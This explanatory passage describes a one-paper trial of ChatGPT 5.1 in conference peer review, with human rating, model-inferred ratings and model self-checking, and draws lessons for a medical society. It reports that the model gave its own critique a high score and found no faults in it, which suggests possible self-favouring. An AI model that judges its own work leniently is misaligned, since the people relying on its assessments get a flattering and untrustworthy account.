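The trial used a single paper that another AI conference had rejected in 2025. Its four reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. In one half of the trial, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique without a rating, and four newly recruited researchers used the critique to rate the paper. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6. All four found this easier than writing a normal review, and three thought it improved their work.

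The ratings were much closer together than the original ones, but this is weak evidence that they were more accurate. All four researchers had read the same critique, and only two had opened the paper. A critique that listed many strengths and weaknesses could have drawn everyone towards the middle of the scale. The medical society would run the same risk if its specialist and methodologist both worked from one model's list of objections.

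In the other half, the model read the original reviews without their ratings and estimated the rating each text implied, giving 6, 8, 6 and 8. The largest gap was for the reviewer who had given the paper a 3. The model estimated a 6 from that review's text and flagged the review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. The model may have been wrong, but such a mismatch gives the person in charge a specific question to ask the reviewer.

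An experienced conference official then considered the results of both halves and rejected the paper, as the conference had done. The official found the decision neither easier nor harder than usual. The trial covered only one paper and had no agreed right answer, so it shows that people can carry out the procedure, but not that it leads to better decisions.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues also had the model check its own critique, a step that was not part of their proposal. It gave the paper an 8 and found no faults in the critique, although it had found faults in all four human reviews. The high rating is weak evidence that the model favours its own work, because it also read the human reviews more generously than their writers' ratings suggested. The lack of criticism is more suspicious, but the model's critique may have had fewer faults.

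Vijayaraghavan and colleagues found that self-checking can also replace right answers with wrong ones. They asked a single agent to verify its answer to the invoice task in five runs where the answer was right, and it switched to a wrong answer in three. But because they included only right answers, checking could not have improved the score. The medical society could run a fairer test on old guidelines with known errors. It would ask the drafting model to recheck both sound and faulty recommendations, give the same ones to a second model, and count the errors each model corrected and introduced.
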